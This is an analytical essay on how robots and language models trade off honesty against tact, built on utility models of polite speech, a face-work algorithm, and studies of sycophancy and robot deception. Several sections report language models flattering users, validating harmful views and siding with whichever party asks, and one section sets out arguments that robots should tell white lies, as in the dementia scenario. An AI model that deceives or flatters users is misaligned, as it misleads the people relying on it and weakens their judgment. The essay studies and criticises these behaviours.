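The probability of each wording is exp(α × U), where U is the wording's utility, divided by the sum of these values for all the wordings, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the wording with the highest utility. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the speaker almost always picks that wording.

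### The robot checks a conversion

The model requires an example with degrees of error, and the salt example has none because a container either holds salt or doesn't. In a more suitable example, a cook has converted a recipe from American cups to grams and asks the robot to check the result. The conversion could be right (worth 2 to the cook), slightly off (worth 1) or badly wrong (worth 0), and in this case it is badly wrong. All the numbers here are invented.

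The second column of the table shows what the cook would believe after each reply. For presentational utility, suppose the robot should come across as both honest and kind, and the cook would think it 20% likely to be both after "that's wrong", 60% after "that's not quite right" and 20% after "that's fine". Each word lowers a reply's utility by 0.05.

| Reply | Badly wrong / slightly off / right | U_inf | U_soc | U_pres | Cost |
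|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | 80% / 20% / 0% | −0.22 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.10 |
| "That's not quite right" | 30% / 60% / 10% | −1.20 | 0.80 | −0.51 | 0.20 |
| "That's fine" | 5% / 15% / 80% | −3.00 | 1.75 | −1.61 | 0.10 |

Now give the robot weights of 0.35 for informing, 0.15 for pleasing and 0.50 for presentation. The utility of "that's not quite right" is 0.35 × (−1.20) + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.50 × (−0.51) − 0.20, or about −0.76. "That's wrong" comes to −0.95 and "that's fine" to −1.69. With α at 3, the robot chooses the soft correction 62% of the time. Other weights give very different robots:

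| Weights for informing, pleasing, presentation | "That's wrong" | "That's not quite right" | "That's fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 89% | 10% | under 1% |
| 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 6% | 23% | 70% |

Under the middle weights, the robot chooses the soft reply, "that's not quite right", most often, but this reply leaves the cook thinking a small error is twice as likely as a large one. The designer can reconcile tact and honesty better by adding a sentence to the robot's list, such as "That's wrong, but cups confuse many people." Suppose this sentence informs the cook as well as "that's wrong" and makes the robot seem as considerate as "that's not quite right". Even with a length penalty of 0.35 for its seven words, the robot would choose it 46% of the time under the middle weights, against 34% for "that's not quite right". Much of the conflict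 between honesty and tact came from giving the robot only three sentences to choose from.

That result depends on a number supplied by hand, though. Yoon and colleagues' model judges kindness only by how good the words make the work sound, and the seven-word reply makes the conversion sound just as bad as "that's wrong" does. The model therefore covers one part of what Brown and Levinson described, making the bad news itself milder, but leaves out the apologies and reassurance people put around it.

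### What people say about a bad poem

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants read short scenes. In one, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Each scene showed Ann's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and one of three goals for her reply: to give accurate and informative feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. Participants then chose what Ann would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Each person responded to twelve scenes, one for every combination of goal and rating.

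When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, people chose indirect negations such as "It wasn't terrible". As the poem got worse, they chose these more often than when Ann had only one of the two goals. Yoon and colleagues had preregistered this prediction and their analysis.

They also compared the full model with versions that left out one or two of the aims. The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices. A version without social utility accounted for 96%, but a comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when describing the worst poems.

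The weights that best fitted people's choices give the case for tact some support:

| Ann's goal | Informing | Pleasing | Presentation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Adding kindness to Ann's goals left the weight on informing unchanged at 0.36. The weight on pleasing rose a little, and the impression Ann was trying to make became kinder. This fits the claim that people can be tactful without caring less about the truth. But presentation had the largest weight under every goal, so a lot of this politeness is about how the speaker comes across, and it isn't obvious that a robot should copy that part.

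The phrase "not terrible" may also mislead more when it comes from a robot than when it comes from a friend. Taken literally, it doesn't fit a poem that deserves no hearts. It works because listeners suspect that the speaker is being nice and lower their estimate. A user who expects robots to be blunt may not do this, and would then take "it wasn't terrible" as a modest compliment.

The experiment doesn't settle that, because nobody in it received feedback. Participants chose lines for a fictional speaker, so the results show what people think a tactful person would say, not whether Bob understood or felt better. Bob had also asked for an opinion, unlike the cook reaching for the salt. Some polite phrases may also be partly customary. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes a model that combines what works for the speaker with what their community expects.

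### The same test for language models

Robots increasingly get their words from large language models, so how those models balance honesty and tact matters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave Yoon and colleagues' scenes to chatbot models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the weights that best explained their answers. The models chose among the same eight phrases, with quality on a scale of one to five stars. The tests used only text and involved no robot, and newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

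Without instructions about goals, the models favoured being informative. Versions that reasoned before answering did so more strongly, with φ, which runs from 0 to 1, about 0.2 higher. Telling a model to be informative, to make the person feel good, or to do both shifted its weights in the expected directions, but much further than the same goals shifted people's. Asking for both gave a more even mix than the default.

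The instruction to make someone feel good had a more worrying effect. Murthy and colleagues had guessed that sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy, would appear in the model as a high weight on presentation, or looking kind, and little weight on actually informing or pleasing the listener. All three model families moved to this pattern. People given a similar goal instead put more weight on pleasing the listener, which rose to 0.31, the highest in any condition. A designer who writes "be kind" into a robot's instructions could therefore get a robot that puts seeming kind ahead of informing or pleasing the listener, so "be kind and accurate" looks like a safer instruction.

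In a second set of tests, Murthy and colleagues followed two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on human or synthetic preferences. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of preference data or training method, although data that emphasised truthfulness did raise the weight on informing. If the same holds for larger models, a robot maker's choice of language model will largely determine the robot's balance between candour and comfort, and later tuning will only adjust it.

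These weights are estimates from multiple-choice answers, and different combinations of weights can be hard to tell apart. On answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back, the average squared error was 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with randomly drawn ones, but beating random weights is not a demanding test. We can also learn little about free conversation from eight fixed phrases. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao studied people and language models on both fixed choices and open-ended replies, and found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier work on politeness.

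### Face-work in a shared decision

A robot can also correct someone without speaking, for example by moving water back to first on a list of supplies after the person has put it third. Jeong and Hoffman (2020) designed an algorithm for this situation in *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, taking the term "face-work" from Goffman.

In their task, a person and an animated robot arm on a web page choose five of eight items for surviving in a desert and rank them. The person first makes a ranking alone. The two then take turns adding, removing or swapping items until they agree, and the robot gives a reason for each of its moves. For every move *m* that it could make, the robot calculates:

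Score(m) = (C − D) × F

C and D measure how good the resulting list would be by the robot's own lights. C is the number of pairs of items that would stand in the same order as in the robot's preferred ranking, and D is the distance between the two rankings. F is a measure of decorum, and it takes one of three values:

- F = 2 if the move puts an item at a rank that both the robot and the person originally wanted for it.
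- F = 0 if the move undoes something the person did in their last turn, or repeats any earlier move by the robot.
- F = 1 for everything else.

The robot makes the move with the highest score. Suppose it put the water first and the person then moved it to third. Again using invented numbers, putting the water back in first place has a C − D of 12, but it would reverse the person's choice, so F is 0 and the score is 0. Putting the water second has a C − D of 9 and an F of 1, so it scores 9. Moving a mirror to the rank they both wanted has a C − D of 6 and an F of 2, so it scores 12 and the robot moves the mirror. Without such a point of agreement, the robot would put the water second, which looks like a compromise, and Jeong and Hoffman describe this as a useful side effect. The robot also phrases its requests indirectly. If it wants the knife higher on the list, it asks whether the two of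 them could move it up and doesn't order the person to do so.

The formula can fail when the shared list is very far from the robot's own. D may then be larger than C for every permitted move, which makes all of their scores negative. A forbidden move scores zero, so the robot would choose one of the moves that F was supposed to rule out. Doubling a negative score also lowers an agreeable move's score further. Both problems would make the robot rudest when the disagreement was greatest. Removing forbidden moves before scoring the rest would fix the first problem, and adding a constant to keep every C − D above zero would fix both.

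It is still unclear whether people like working with this robot. In 2020, Jeong and Hoffman planned to have each participant work with one agent that used face-work and one that did not, then rate their trust in each. Jeong wrote in 2021 that the experiments had taken place, and the pair's project page describes a comparison with an agent that always makes the optimal move, but neither source gives any results.

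### Giving up the right answer

One objection is that a robot built like this may give up a correct answer to avoid conflict. Both formulas allow this, and a reader can see exactly where.

The model of polite speech can favor a falsehood partly because social utility doesn't depend on the truth. "That's fine" earns its 1.75 whether the conversion is right or badly wrong. Presentational utility can push the same way, because a speaker who mainly wants to look kind will overpraise. Only informational utility counts against a falsehood, and its penalty is limited because the model treats the meanings of words as matters of degree. In the example, a cook who hears "that's fine" still gives a 5% chance to a bad error, so the penalty is 3.00, and the social gain can exceed it if pleasing has enough weight. If the words had strict meanings that ruled out the truth, the penalty would be infinite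 and the robot would never choose them as long as informing had any weight. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*, an earlier paper on polite speech, notes that conflict between the two aims sometimes produces white lies.

Putting more weight on informing makes these lies rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The robot with the middle weights says "that's fine" 4% of the time, or in response to about one in 25 such errors. With α at 1, the figure rises to 18%. Either rate would be too high for a robot that checks medicines.

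A floor on informativeness would solve this. Before comparing utilities, the robot would discard every wording that leaves the listener too unlikely to believe the truth:

Keep w only if P(s | w) ≥ τ

Setting the threshold τ at 0.25 rules out "that's fine", because that reply leaves the cook only 5% likely to believe that the conversion is badly wrong. Even the robot weighted mostly towards pleasing then has to correct the cook, choosing "that's not quite right" 79% of the time and "that's wrong" the other 21%. Setting τ at 0.5 also rules out "that's not quite right", so the robot can be tactful only by adding something to the full truth, as in the sentence about cups. The weights would still affect how the robot words its correction, but they could not make it approve the error.

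In the face-work algorithm, F can override the correct answer. Multiplying by zero cancels a move's value however large it is, so the robot gives up the water as readily as the sunglasses. The ban on repeats lasts the whole session, so once the person has moved the water out of first place, the robot can't put it back there, even if the person would have changed their mind. F also doubles the score of agreeable moves, so one of them beats an ordinary move that is nearly twice as good.

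The equivalent floor would limit how much quality the robot can sacrifice for decorum. In the example, the best available move has a C − D of 12. If the robot may give up at most 4 points, the mirror (6) is ruled out and the robot moves the water to second place (9). If it may give up at most 2, it has to move the water to first place, reversing the person's choice. Jeong and Hoffman's robot also explains its moves, so it could take a gentler approach by leaving the water where the person put it and saying that it would still rank the water first. The person would then know what the robot actually recommends and keep control of the list.

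Jeong accepts that face-work can reduce performance and that it might be irresponsible for an agent to hold back its best suggestion. But Jeong also thinks that saving a collaborator's face may sometimes justify deception, and mentions work by Elmalech and colleagues in which wrong answers that matched people's intuitions made them more receptive to right ones later, which improved average performance. A floor would rule out that tactic, which would be a real loss if the early errors did little harm. The tactic also risks revealing the robot's motive. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to the family of models that Yoon and colleagues use, explains that someone who knows both the truth and what the speaker said can work out the speaker's likely goals. A cook who hears "that's fine" and then takes a ruined cake out of the oven could tell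 that the robot had been trying to please.

The floor is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of how people will interpret its words. Yoon and colleagues estimated literal meanings by asking 51 people. The designer of a kitchen robot would need to ask people what they understand when a robot says "that's not quite right", and whether they would redo the conversion or just add a spoonful of flour.

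## The case for letting some mistakes pass

Some mistakes aren't worth mentioning, however gently the robot words the correction. A cook who mispronounces the name of a French dessert while alone in the kitchen loses nothing by it. A correction would interrupt them and sting a little without improving the dessert. A robot that listens all day could catch dozens of slips like this, and a cook who hears about every one may have stopped listening by the time the robot points out a mistake that would spoil the food, such as adding too much salt.

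A small change to the GAVA calculation, which weighs the cost of contradicting a user against the cost of looking or asking, can represent this. GAVA includes a penalty for contradicting a user who is right, but no cost for embarrassing a user who is wrong. With that cost added, and π again standing for the probability that the user is right, the robot compares two figures:

Expected loss from silence = (1 − π) × harm done by the mistake

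Expected loss from correcting = π × penalty for a false correction + cost of interruption and embarrassment

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that a cook has made a mistake. In invented units, an interruption does 0.1 of harm and a false correction adds 1, so speaking has an expected harm of 0.2. If the mistake is a mispronounced French word that does 0.05 of harm, silence has an expected harm of only 0.045, and the robot should keep quiet. If the mistake is putting salt instead of sugar in a cake, which does 5 of harm, silence has an expected harm of 4.5, and the robot should speak. With these values, the robot should speak when the mistake would do more than about 0.22 of harm. But the robot has to estimate that harm, and it may underestimate the harm of a mispronunciation if it doesn't know that the cook has an interview at a French restaurant tomorrow.

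### Why a robot might need to deceive

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell go much further, arguing in a 2017 book chapter that robots need to be able to deceive people to fit into human society. As Danaher explains in *Robot Betrayal*, their account starts from the standing norms of a conversation, the rules each speaker expects the other to follow. Truthfulness is usually one of them, and politeness may be another. A speaker deceives by breaking a standing norm to serve a further goal, which Isaac and Bridewell call an ulterior motive.

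On this account, a true statement can deceive, for example when a speaker uses an irrelevant truth as a distraction. An evasion may be acceptable. If a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you reply, "You must have put a lot of work into it", you have avoided the question, but in a way that meets the standards expected in a friendly conversation.

According to Tech4Future, Isaac and Bridewell want people to judge a deception by its goal rather than by whether the statement was true. In an interview with Gizmodo, Isaac gave the example of a murderer who asks a robot where to find the intended victim. A robot that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way instead of only staying silent. Most of their examples are milder. Isaac mentioned complimenting a colleague's haircut, which shows that you care about them whether or not you like the haircut. Bridewell mentioned the engineer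 in *Star Trek* who triples every time estimate, which makes the engineer look brilliant but also protects the captain's plans from small delays.

Bridewell listed what a robot would need to deceive well. It would have to represent other people's beliefs and goals separately from its own, represent ulterior motives, and know the standing norms that those motives can override. A robot needs many of these abilities just to notice that a cook has mistaken salt for sugar. The ability to correct false beliefs is therefore hard to separate from the ability to create them, and a designer who wants a robot only to correct them has to deliberately rule out creating them.

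The murderer example shows that lying can be right in an emergency, when the person deceived is about to do something terrible. It applies less well to the cook, who is the robot's own user and is relying on it for information.

Judging by motive also requires knowing whose motive it is. Danaher points out that a robot's ulterior goals will often come from its designers or manufacturer. A robot might say "The cake looks fine" to spare the cook's feelings or to keep the cook paying a subscription. Bridewell responds to such worries by saying that nobody is forced to believe a robot, since people weigh up what they hear and its source. That is true in principle, but the Swedish students who discussed electric circuits with a robot usually gave way to it, even when it was wrong.

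### A question about a dead husband

The rule that a robot should never lie is hardest to defend when a person with dementia asks for a husband or wife who has died. Rosero and colleagues (2024) wrote such a case for an experiment in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, has a robot at home that does chores and monitors her mood and vital signs. She asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but her illness prevents her from remembering. The robot tells her he will be home soon.

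Most reasons for correcting people are weak in Maria's case. A cook who is told about the salt remembers long enough to put the container down, but Maria may hear of Steven's death as if for the first time, grieve, forget and ask again. The truth could hurt her repeatedly without leaving her any better informed. Ignoring the question doesn't help much either, because she will probably repeat it.

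But the lie could cause problems that the scenario leaves out. If Maria expects Steven soon, she may refuse dinner until he arrives or go outside to look for him. Her daughter may give her a different answer that evening. The robot also can't go along with all of Maria's false beliefs, because it must correct her if she wrongly believes that she has taken her tablets.

The robot can do something other than announce the death or invent a return. "He isn't here just now" is true, but it misleads Maria almost as much as the lie does. Asking what she and Steven liked to do in the evenings changes the subject without claiming that he is alive, although she may still conclude that he is coming back. "It sounds as if you miss him. Shall we look at the photographs?" responds to the feeling that may have prompted the question and says nothing false. This may not always work, and if Maria asks directly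 whether Steven is alive, the robot must again choose whether to tell her that he has died.

Rosero and colleagues recruited participants online and kept 498 of them. Each read one of three scenarios, which follow Danaher's distinction between deceiving people about the outside world, hiding an ability the robot has, and suggesting a feeling or ability it lacks. One was the scenario about Maria. In another, a housekeeping robot secretly filmed a guest in a holiday rental. In the third, a robot in a home goods store complained that it would be sore after carrying a couch, though it has no feelings. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

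| What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria that her husband would be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 |
| Secretly filmed a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 |
| Complained of soreness it couldn't feel | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint about soreness, yet their approval of the two differed by 62 points. This fits Isaac and Bridewell's view that people judge a deception by its purpose. Participants' answers when Rosero and colleagues asked how they would justify each robot's behaviour also fit this view. For Maria's robot, 64 people mentioned preventing harm, 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, and 10 said that nothing could justify it. For the filming robot, 23 mentioned safety or robberies and 15 mentioned checking the quality of its work, but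 58 said that nothing could justify it. In the filming case, 111 participants also named the property's owner or manager as a deceiver.

However, approval for lying to Maria was mild, and opinions varied widely (the standard deviation was 59 points). Asking people how they would justify something also invites them to find a justification, whether or not they believe it. More importantly, nobody rated a robot that told Maria the truth or suggested looking at photographs, so the results don't show whether people prefer the lie to those alternatives. The participants, whose average age was 37, were judging a paragraph of text, and only 110 of the 169 who read about Maria clearly identified the lie as the behaviour they had in mind. Families and professional carers might answer differently.

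### A lie that gives itself away

In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II look for a way to keep the benefits of deception while making it less hidden. They are interested in deception that helps the person deceived, such as a doctor giving a placebo or a rescuer playing down an injury to keep a victim calm. They use a classification from the economists Erat and Gneezy, in which an altruistic white lie helps the hearer but leaves the speaker worse off, and a "Pareto" white lie helps both. The lie to Maria looks altruistic, but if calmer patients also save a care company money, the lie helps the company too, which gives it a reason to use the lie more often than Maria needs.

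Esposito and colleagues propose that a robot telling a beneficial lie should show signs of deception that seem involuntary, such as fidgeting, blinking more or smiling less. They hope this "leakage" will make the robot more transparent and limit any loss of trust. They plan to test the idea in a low-stakes problem-solving game with students.

This seems unlikely to help Maria. The fidgeting can protect her only if she notices and understands it, and then the lie no longer comforts her. Even healthy adults would struggle to interpret it, since Esposito and colleagues themselves report that most signs of human lying are unreliable. The fidgeting is also a pretence, because it suggests a nervousness that the robot doesn't have. Rosero and colleagues' participants disapproved of a similar pretence in the shop robot. A note in Maria's care record of what the robot told her would be more useful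 to her family.

### How sparing people turns into flattering them

Critics of white lies worry mainly that they will become a habit. A robot that holds back whenever the truth would hurt may become sycophantic, telling people whatever they want to hear. Most of the evidence for this comes from text chatbots, which have no body and usually answer people who have chosen to ask them something.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a language model would agree with a stated belief, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Users rarely state their beliefs so directly when they want advice, so the ELEPHANT benchmark measures four less obvious behaviours:

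- Validation means reassuring users about their feelings or views, even when this may do harm.
- Indirectness means offering vague suggestions where the user needs clear guidance.
- Framing means accepting a doubtful assumption in what the user says.
- Moral sycophancy means siding with whichever party to a conflict happens to be asking.

The reply "two hundred grams" to the cook holding the salt is framing sycophancy in a kitchen. For each of the first three behaviours, a model's score is its average difference from people who answered the same questions:

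S = (1/N) × Σ (s_model − s_human)

N is the number of questions, and each *s* is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time. On 3,027 requests for advice, the averages across eleven models were:

| Behaviour | Models | People | Difference in points |
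|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the user | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Avoiding clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% | 28 |

Cheng and colleagues measured moral sycophancy using 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in each case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and the models being tested judged both versions. In 48% of the pairs, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Unusual moral standards can't explain this, because any consistent standard would treat the two sides differently.

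The other scores need more caution. The indirectness measure would count many of the hedges and hints that Brown and Levinson regarded as ordinary politeness, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount depends on the situation and the culture. People also accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, so letting a doubtful assumption pass is normal human behaviour. The models did it more often and across all kinds of cases, as one would expect if it were a default response rather than one adapted to each case.

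### What approval does to people

Several of the same researchers later studied the effect on users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They found that, on average, eleven language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than it sounds. People affirmed the user in 39% of general advice cases, and according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, even the least affirming model was 38 points above that.

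The models also affirmed 51% of users whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The Decoder reports rates from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, and their rates may differ.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then compared replies that endorsed the user's conduct with replies that disapproved of it. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them wrong. In the other, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed people's views compared with the critical ones.

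| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the conflict could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. They may appear in what people write as well as in their ratings. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

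People nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% better and were 13% more willing to return to it. Their trust in its ability and reliability (performance trust) was 6% to 8% higher, and their trust in its sincerity and good intentions (moral trust) was 6% to 9% higher. A company that trains a robot to please its users could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to. The ELEPHANT team similarly found that the human preference datasets developers use to train models tended to reward sycophantic answers.

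Sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgment of the conflict whether their tone was warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like. So a designer can't solve the problem by giving a robot a flat voice and removing the compliments if it still approves of what the user did.

These experiments don't show that silence is as harmful as flattery. Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so part of the gap may exist because criticism helped. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. That is a serious problem for a robot that lets mistakes pass, and it may be worse for one that usually speaks up. If a robot has warned a cook about the salt, the oven temperature and the missing eggs, the cook will reasonably take its silence about the baking time to mean the time is right.

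In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) found that flattery can also reduce trust. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced position, and that either complimented them or stayed neutral. Moving towards the user's opinion made people see the complimentary chatbot as less authentic and trust it less, but made them see the neutral one as more authentic and trust it more.

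This seems to conflict with the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found, but their participants had no balanced opening position to compare the model's approval with. The two studies also agree on one detail, since sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was warm in the *Science* experiment that varied style. Sun and Wang's topic was a matter of opinion, so their chatbot wasn't overlooking a factual mistake. Still, their result suggests that users may become suspicious of a robot that gushes but miss the sycophancy in one that agrees calmly.

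### From chatbots back to robots

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a robot in the same room as its user. *Robotic Sycophancy* (2026) uses 23 older and newer studies to identify what researchers should measure and how, but as a scoping review it maps the field and doesn't estimate the size of an effect. It describes sycophancy in social robots as an emerging threat and calls for research on whether sycophantic robots influence people's decisions too much and lead people to trust the robots more than they should.

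A tutoring robot can confirm a student's mistake even when its designers try to prevent this. *Teachy Mini* (Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a small desktop robot that speaks through an OpenAI model and helps university students learn from lecture slides. The designers instruct the robot to be truthful, admit uncertainty and cite the relevant slide when it refers to course material. The paper still lists confirming students' wrong statements among the risks of such robots.

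The instructions for handling a wrong answer are much gentler than a plain correction. The robot should avoid rejecting the answer directly, briefly acknowledge the student's attempt, and identify what is partly right or where the reasoning goes wrong. It then asks one guiding question, and gives a small hint only after a second failed attempt. Like the courtesy Goffman described, this gives students a moment to catch their own mistakes, and it is good teaching if they do. But if a language model acknowledges the attempt well and handles the other steps badly, the student will think the answer was right.

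Vonschallen and colleagues tested Teachy Mini with 24 people, who learned about research methods either with it or with a control robot that had the same hardware and language model but not the special design. Participants rated Teachy Mini as behaving more responsibly. The two groups did not differ significantly in motivation, acceptance of the robot or learning, but such a small study could easily have missed a real difference. The higher ratings are encouraging, but they can't show whether the robot corrected students' mistakes, because students who leave with an uncorrected mistake don't know they have one.

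### Mistakes a robot could let pass

Someone who argues that robots should let some mistakes pass could still accept two limits. First, the stakes should be low, so the robot can ignore a mispronounced dessert but not a missed dose of medication. Second, no decision should depend on the mistake. If the user is about to phone a bakery and order the dessert by the wrong name, the robot should mention it. In most lessons, the robot should also correct a student's wrong answer, because the student will go on to use it.

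The robot should also say nothing false. It can leave the uneven onions alone, but if the cook asks whether they are even, it can't say yes. This limit would rule out the white lies Isaac and Bridewell defend, though not the reply about the poem. They could fairly object that a kind lie is better than a cruel truth, and that objection is hardest to answer for Maria's question. But a family or a regulator can check whether a robot's statements are true more easily than whether a false one was meant to be kind or to keep customers coming back by flattering them. If carers decide that Maria needs an exception, they can make one, write it down and review it, instead of leaving a robot to decide when people are better off deceived.

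Staying silent about a harmless mistake can still mislead a user who expects to hear about every one. The robot could deal with this by saying on its first day that it doesn't mention small slips unless asked. A cook learning French can then ask it to correct them.

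## Do people accept a robot's correction, and do they trust it less afterwards?

Acceptance of a robot's correction, meaning that a person changes their belief or action, is a different outcome from regard, meaning how much they trust and like the robot afterwards. A cook who hears "That is salt" might put the container down but resent the robot for mentioning it, or might like the robot and thank it but pour the salt anyway. An experiment that measures only one of these outcomes can make a correction look better or worse than it was.

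Whether people accept a robot's correction seems to be separate from whether they trust the robot afterwards. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* reports on reactance, the irritation people feel when something seems to limit their freedom. Reactance strongly predicted what participants said about trusting a persuasive robot, but not whether they behaved as if they trusted it.

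Chatbot research has found similar gaps. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed contested policies or wrote emails with different versions of a chatbot. They rated sycophantic versions higher for respect and satisfaction than a version instructed to put accuracy first, but the study detected no difference in how often their opinions changed. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people learned that a chatbot had told them something false. The chatbot kept its credibility only if it corrected the error itself, not if a web page or an expert chatbot did so.

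### The ball that moved

In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a robot corrects a false belief. At the University of Manchester, 98 people played a game with the robot Pepper. Each participant picked a paper showing three colours in a certain order, such as green, blue, red, and had to help Pepper work out the order. The experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes while the participant watched. While the participant was out of the room filling in a questionnaire, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

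Participants returned believing the balls were still where they had been a few minutes earlier. They asked for the balls one at a time, and Pepper pointed to a box. If a participant in one group of 50 objected that the ball was in a different box, Pepper explained that they were mistaken, and they could accept or dismiss the correction. With the other 48 people, Pepper went along with what they said.

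Pepper chose its responses using a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. The network had seven variables:

- the arrangement of the balls that the person believes in, which has six possible values because three balls can go into three boxes in six orders
- the actual arrangement, with the same six values
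- the ball the person has asked for
- the robot's previous action
- the robot's next action, which is to point left, middle or right, or to correct the belief
- the person's reply, yes or no
- the person's updated belief

The table for the next action gives this probability:

P(next action | believed arrangement, actual arrangement, ball requested, previous action)

Suppose the participant saw red, green and blue balls go into the boxes from left to right, and the experimenter then swapped red and green. The participant asks for green, Pepper points left, and the participant says no. The participant believes green is in the middle, the green ball is on the left, and pointing left has failed, so the network's best next action is to correct the belief. Hellou and colleagues trained the network on simulated data covering every situation the game could produce. The task was easier than a kitchen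 robot's would be, because Pepper started with a record of exactly what the person had seen.

Only 8 of the 50 people (16%) accepted the correction. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

Hellou and colleagues had predicted that people would trust the correcting robot more, find it warmer and more competent, and think it better at understanding minds. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Ratings of discomfort did not differ significantly either, so the correction did not clearly make people more uncomfortable.

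The statistics published by Hellou and colleagues are compatible with a gain or loss of trust of up to about half a standard deviation, so they don't show that corrections leave trust unchanged. The researchers describe their sample as large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations with 80% power. By the usual calculation, two groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations.

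The two groups also had very similar experiences. When a participant dismissed the correction, Pepper used the same wrong order of colours as the robot that never corrected anyone. In the example above, it would announce red, blue, green instead of green, blue, red. By design, the game ended in failure for 90 of the 98 people, and the only difference for 42 of them was that they had first rejected the robot's correction.

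### The eight who believed it

Hellou and colleagues found no difference between the groups, then split the 50 people by whether they had accepted the correction. The eight who accepted it rated the robot about 1.7 points higher on moral trust (sincerity and good intentions) than the 42 who refused, on a scale from 0 to 7. They also agreed more strongly that the robot had followed their instructions. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust.

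It may, but this is weak evidence. In a group of eight, one person who answers 7 instead of 3 raises the average by half a point. The researchers also made the split after the planned comparisons had found nothing, and then checked several ratings, which raises the chance of finding a difference by luck.

The most serious problem is that participants sorted themselves into these two groups, which a larger sample would not fix. People who already thought robots were honest would be more likely both to accept the correction and to give a high rating later. Several of those who accepted mentioned a general trust in technology and its precision. The eight who accepted also won the game. Pepper announced the final order before participants filled in the trust questionnaire, so these eight had just seen the robot succeed, while the other 42 had just seen it fail.

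### Why 42 people refused

Some participants told the researchers that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot, which could explain many of the refusals. The experimenter had welcomed them, explained the rules and put the balls in the boxes in front of them. To believe Pepper, they had to conclude that the experimenter had secretly moved a ball while they were out of the room. Others said they were "surprised and suspicious" when the robot corrected them, which is a reasonable reaction to an odd claim in a psychology experiment.

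Other research also suggests that people defer less to robots than to humans. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a robot or human coach urged people to continue a tedious visual search after they had asked to stop. People obeyed the robots for up to 11 minutes, but obeyed the human more. How human the robot looked made little difference.

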